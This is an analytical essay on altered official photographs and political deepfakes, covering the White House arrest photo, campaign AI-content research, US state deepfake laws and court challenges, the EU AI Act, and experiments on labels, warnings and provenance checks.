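The altered arrest photograph got through the first three steps within days. Reporters exposed the edit, and the National Press Photographers Association condemned it, calling the integrity of photographs essential to public trust and the historical record. The chain failed at the last step, when the White House answered that the memes would continue. A much angrier public might not have changed that answer.

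### When the government posts the picture

When a forged campaign ad attacks a candidate, the candidate has a press office, lawyers and a party with every reason to expose it before the election. A private citizen whom the government depicts in a forged image has fewer defenders, and the government may hold the only other recording. *Beware* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, treats the Levy Armstrong case as a further reason to defend people's right to record law enforcement.

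Some of the people who could penalize officials for such images also work for the government. Attorney General Pam Bondi herself announced Levy Armstrong's arrest. The defence attorney Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that he would try to use the altered picture as evidence of a political prosecution, since the White House controls Bondi. Ron Kuby said he would work hard to stop officials from doing it again. A judge can consider such arguments whether or not the public is angry. But Levy Armstrong could raise them only because she faced charges, and someone officials had only mocked would have no criminal case in which to complain.

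Voters judge a government on prices, wars and much else, so a doctored photograph is unlikely to decide many votes. Day-to-day restraint has to come from reporters, legislators, courts and the officials' own colleagues, all of whom use official pictures as evidence. If they cannot rely on the pictures, they lose some of the information they need for oversight, as well as a means of punishing deception.

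### What 12,977 candidates published

Laws on deceptive media could partly replace public anger, because they can punish a forgery even if it upsets nobody. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined whether American candidates use less AI where such laws apply. They listed 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025, collected what text and images they could find from campaign websites, X accounts and emails, and ran them through AI detectors. The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

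The researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (only AI content). Between 2024 and 2025, the average rose from 0.057 to 0.076 in races for state houses of representatives and from 0.055 to 0.089 in races for state senates. It more than doubled for the U.S. House, from 0.062 to 0.135, but the 2025 figure comes from about a dozen candidates in special elections. Incumbents produced about 20% less AI content than challengers.

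Hardly any candidates disclosed their use of AI-made content. One campaign website carried a disclosure. The researchers checked 505 of the flagged images on X by hand and found no label from the candidate or the platform on any of them.

The image result is less damning than it sounds, because some of the flagged pictures may have been genuine photographs, which need no AI label. The researchers had tested their image detector on 340 pictures from an earlier study, half of them AI-made. It got 78.3% right, wrongly flagged 5.2% and wrongly cleared 16.5%. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 340 pictures, which means the detector flagged about 10% of the genuine ones. At that rate, false alarms alone would have exceeded the 6.1% of campaign pictures it flagged in total. The false alarm rate must therefore have been lower for the campaign pictures, but nobody knows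 how much lower.

Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure found the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. If voters penalise candidates for disclosing and seldom learn about unlabelled AI content, an unenforced disclosure rule hurts honest campaigns more than dishonest ones.

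The researchers compared candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with candidates in the same state before it, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices they found no measurable difference (−0.018 on a transformed version of the score, with a confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023). Federal candidates running under a state law used slightly less AI (−0.035, from −0.064 to −0.005). The estimate for state office candidates was similar but not reliably different from zero (−0.026, from −0.076 to 0.024), so the laws may not have worked differently in federal races. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

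The results also do not show that the laws failed. The researchers counted all detectable AI content, including routine text, while most of the laws cover only deceptive material. The researchers also left out video. A law could have stopped every deceptive deepfake in a state and barely changed this score.

### State laws and the courts

The researchers list 26 states that passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit some deepfakes, and the other 24 require disclosure. Ten of the laws apply all year. Most of the rest apply only in the 90 days before an election, and the Texas law covers only the last 30 days. Several states let a candidate sue, and others impose fines or prison terms. The prison terms can reach five years in Michigan, Minnesota and Mississippi.

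Oregon's election law covers material that would give a reasonable person a "materially different understanding or impression" from the original. The tearful photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would probably meet that test, but she was not a candidate. Minnesota, where agents arrested her, also has an election law on deepfakes. It makes spreading one a crime only if it is done near an election or party convention, without the depicted person's consent, and with the aim of harming a candidate or influencing the result.

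Minnesota's law against political deepfakes remains in force, though the courts have not decided whether it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued over it in September 2024. Kohls had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody ad. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the trial judge ruled that the law did not cover his videos because he had labelled them as parody. Franson had grounds to sue because she had shared a copy that Elon Musk posted without the label. But Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled against her on 9 February 2026, holding that she had undercut her claim of urgency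 by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask the court to block it.

Musk's company X Corp. brought its own challenge to the Minnesota law, arguing that it is overridden by Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The judge dismissed that claim without ruling on free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since amended its complaint, which the state has asked the judge to dismiss.

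Two California laws fared worse in court. AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove deceptive deepfakes of candidates near elections. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing such material and required labels on satire. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, a ruling California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and that AB 2839 violated free speech. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), which describes the case from the plaintiffs' side, he also found AB 2839 too vague because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

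Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law that regulates speech by its content to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose "significant risks to electoral integrity", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, but thought California should have tried fact-checks and counter-speech before censorship. He also rejected the compulsory labels, saying they would "kill the joke".

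Courts have since ruled against similar laws in other states. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law because it discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In September another judge found Montana's law, which requires only a disclaimer on negative political ads containing AI-made content, probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The plaintiffs had objected that the law's exemption for news coverage let institutional media show deepfakes that independent speakers could not (Kiowa County Press, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*).

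Counter-speech, Mendez's alternative to censorship, depends on people who care enough to answer a forgery and on audiences who still listen. It would stop working if the public stopped reacting to forgeries, but there is little evidence that this has happened. Censorship is also dangerous, because officials would decide which political pictures deceive. An administration that calls its own altered photograph a meme could prosecute an opponent for posting an altered photograph.

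### Rules that would reach officials

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Its definition of a user includes public authorities, so a European ministry that posted an altered arrest photograph would have to say so. The duty does not apply where the law authorises the use for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, and a police force might try to claim that this exception covers publicity. Evident satire also needs a disclosure, made in a way that does not spoil the work. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so governments have some control over the penalty for their own deception.

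Critics think the Act's related duty on AI companies to mark their systems' output falls on the wrong people. In Techdirt's *Deepfakes*, Mike Masnick argues that the duty addresses a threat that never really materialised and burdens legitimate users most. This objection is weaker against the duty on governments, since a press office that edits a photograph of an arrest knows it has done so and can easily add a line disclosing the edit.

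American proposals have focused on elections. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown introduced a bill that would require a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. As Gueorguieva and colleagues describe it, the bill would not have covered a still photograph of a protester.

An older American rule that comes closer forbids federal agencies to spend money on publicity or propaganda that Congress has not authorised. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Medicare agency had broken this rule with video segments made to look like independent television news, because viewers could not tell who had produced them. That precedent fits the arrest photograph badly, because the White House posted the image under its own name. The office can also report a violation but cannot punish anyone.

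Congress could require agencies to label altered photographs of real events. The objections that defeated the state laws would mostly not apply, because the First Amendment protects citizens against the government and gives a federal agency no right to deceive them. The obstacle is political, because the president could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

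### Whether labels reduce a deepfake's influence

Labels let every viewer notice a fake, which is the first step of the chain. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video when they know it is fake. In their main experiment, 275 Americans watched an invented local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others a deepfake version. Beforehand, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some a warning that this particular video was a deepfake, and some nothing. A comparison group saw the real performance with the incriminating words drowned out by a slot machine.

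The table shows how many people judged the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the comparison group, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning nearly halved the deepfake's influence on this measure, but almost half of the people who read it still relied on the confession. Two further experiments gave similar results, with 53.3% and 56.0% relying on a deepfake after a specific warning. The second used a different kind of story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. About half of the participants who said they believed the video was fake still treated the confession as evidence.

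An invented scandal is an awkward test of this. Participants had to judge a fictional man, and some may have taken the deepfake as a sign that he was guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem. The groups in the main experiment were also small, at 34 to 48 people each. Still, the result agrees with Hameleers's finding that fact-checks lowered belief in the Pelosi fake without repairing her reputation. Giving people more reasons for doubt may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a later experiment that used a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing someone else.

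The results for the real video matter just as much for oversight. When the researchers falsely labelled the real confession a deepfake, the share of participants who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A government or platform that could attach such labels to genuine recordings would have an effective way to discredit evidence against itself. The general warning also weakened the real confession's influence, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

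### Whether people stop noticing labels

People habituate fastest to frequent, mild stimuli, and a small "AI-generated" tag is both. The best evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day working week. Attention to a repeated warning fell during each day and recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less over time, but those who saw varied designs continued to heed them more than those who saw the same design each time.

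People are meant to act on security warnings but usually not on AI labels, so they may tune out the labels even faster. Nobody has tested whether people tune out AI labels on political images over a campaign.

If viewers stop noticing labels they see often, the broadest labeling laws could do the most damage. Wisconsin's law covers AI content in communications meant to influence an election, whether or not the content is deceptive. Viewers there could see the same notice on a stock shot of a handshake and on a fabricated confession, and learn to ignore it. A law limited to deceptive material would keep the label rare and informative, but someone would have to decide what is deceptive, and California's law ran into trouble over that question. A workable compromise might require a distinctive notice on any realistic picture that shows a real person in an event that did not happen, and exempt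 cartoons and illustrations. Officials would have to judge whether a picture looked realistic, but not whether its political message was fair.

### What provenance checks can establish

Some provenance tools, like Google's SynthID, look for a hidden mark to help establish where a picture came from. SynthID produced contradictory results on the altered arrest photograph, and one test that The Intercept ran at Google's request classified the image as authentic.

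A picture without a mark is not necessarily authentic. The editor may have used another company's software, or something may have damaged the mark. A checker that finds no mark should report only that it found none, since officials could quote the word "authentic" to defend a forgery.

Reporters got better results with other methods. The New York Times ran both pictures through a different detector, Resemble.AI, which found signs of manipulation only in the White House version. The Times also asked Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's picture and got images nearly identical to the one the White House had posted, according to EFF. This showed how easily anyone could have made the edit, but not which tool the White House used, and the original photograph remained the most convincing evidence.

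Colorado's law requires deepfakes to carry metadata, information stored with the file, that identifies the tool and the time of creation. This would help researchers and regulators, but a screenshot strips the data out, and someone intent on deceiving has no reason to include it. The method works better for genuine pictures. If agencies routinely published their original photographs with a verifiable record of when a camera took them, a reporter could check any later version against the original in seconds, and a missing original would raise questions. The record could also disprove a politician's false claim that a genuine photograph was fake. It would not help if the agency withheld the only footage of an event.

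### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

Correcting fake images has the strongest experimental support as a way to keep people's beliefs accurate, but it does not reliably repair reputations and usually comes late. A press office could test a fake on thousands of people before anyone corrected it. Newsrooms could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance who will check official pictures and what they will compare them with.

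Training can help people spot more fakes without making them suspicious of everything. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons ranged from written tips on spotting errors to a game and a practice round with feedback. They improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, and trust in real images held steady. By contrast, media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect in Hameleers's experiment, according to PsyPost. Advice about flawed hands and odd lighting will also become less useful as image generators improve, and getting better at detecting fakes does not make people angrier about them.

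Seeing others condemn a deceptive image may keep people's judgments firm even as their anger fades, though the evidence is a single experiment by Brady and Effron with an imperfect comparison. Threshold models suggest that the people who speak first matter most, so a professional body such as the photographers' association could make it easier for others to object by speaking early. Public condemnation restricts nobody's speech, but it could backfire with the deceiver's supporters if they enjoy seeing their opponents upset. Criticism from the deceiver's own side would probably count for more, but dependable critics of that kind are hard to arrange.

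A platform could vary the wording, position and appearance of its labels so that users keep noticing them. Security research supports the idea, but noticing a label is not enough if half of those who believe it still rely on the video. Labels that state what is false ("she did not cry during this arrest") might work better than labels that state how the picture was made. Experiments on written claims suggest this, since "false" worked better than "disputed". But the person writing the label has to know the facts, and a court might object more to a compulsory correction than to a compulsory disclaimer.

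Courts, auditors and election regulators can act without public outrage. They judge by rules, so repetition should affect them less than it affects voters, though nobody has tested this on regulators. Enforcement is a weakness, as Gueorguieva and colleagues note that state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor AI content. Independence from the government is even harder to secure. Inspectors general audit federal agencies from within, but the president can dismiss them, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A body that answers to the legislature or to several parties would be better protected from the government of the day. To leave citizens' satire alone, its powers could cover only official accounts, where it would publish the original beside any altered picture and order a correction.

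Regular polls could show whether the norm against deception is weakening, though they cannot restore it. In February 2026, 74% of Americans objected to a president posting altered content about real events. Two polls of 1,000 people each, repeating that question, could reliably detect only a change of at least about 5.5 points. Eight such polls, held six months apart, would be enough to detect a steady fall of about four points between the first and the last. A scandal in the month of a poll would still distort its result, so pollsters should also ask each time about an invented politician of no stated party. They could also ask how many other people respondents think would object, and what respondents think of a forgery made without AI.
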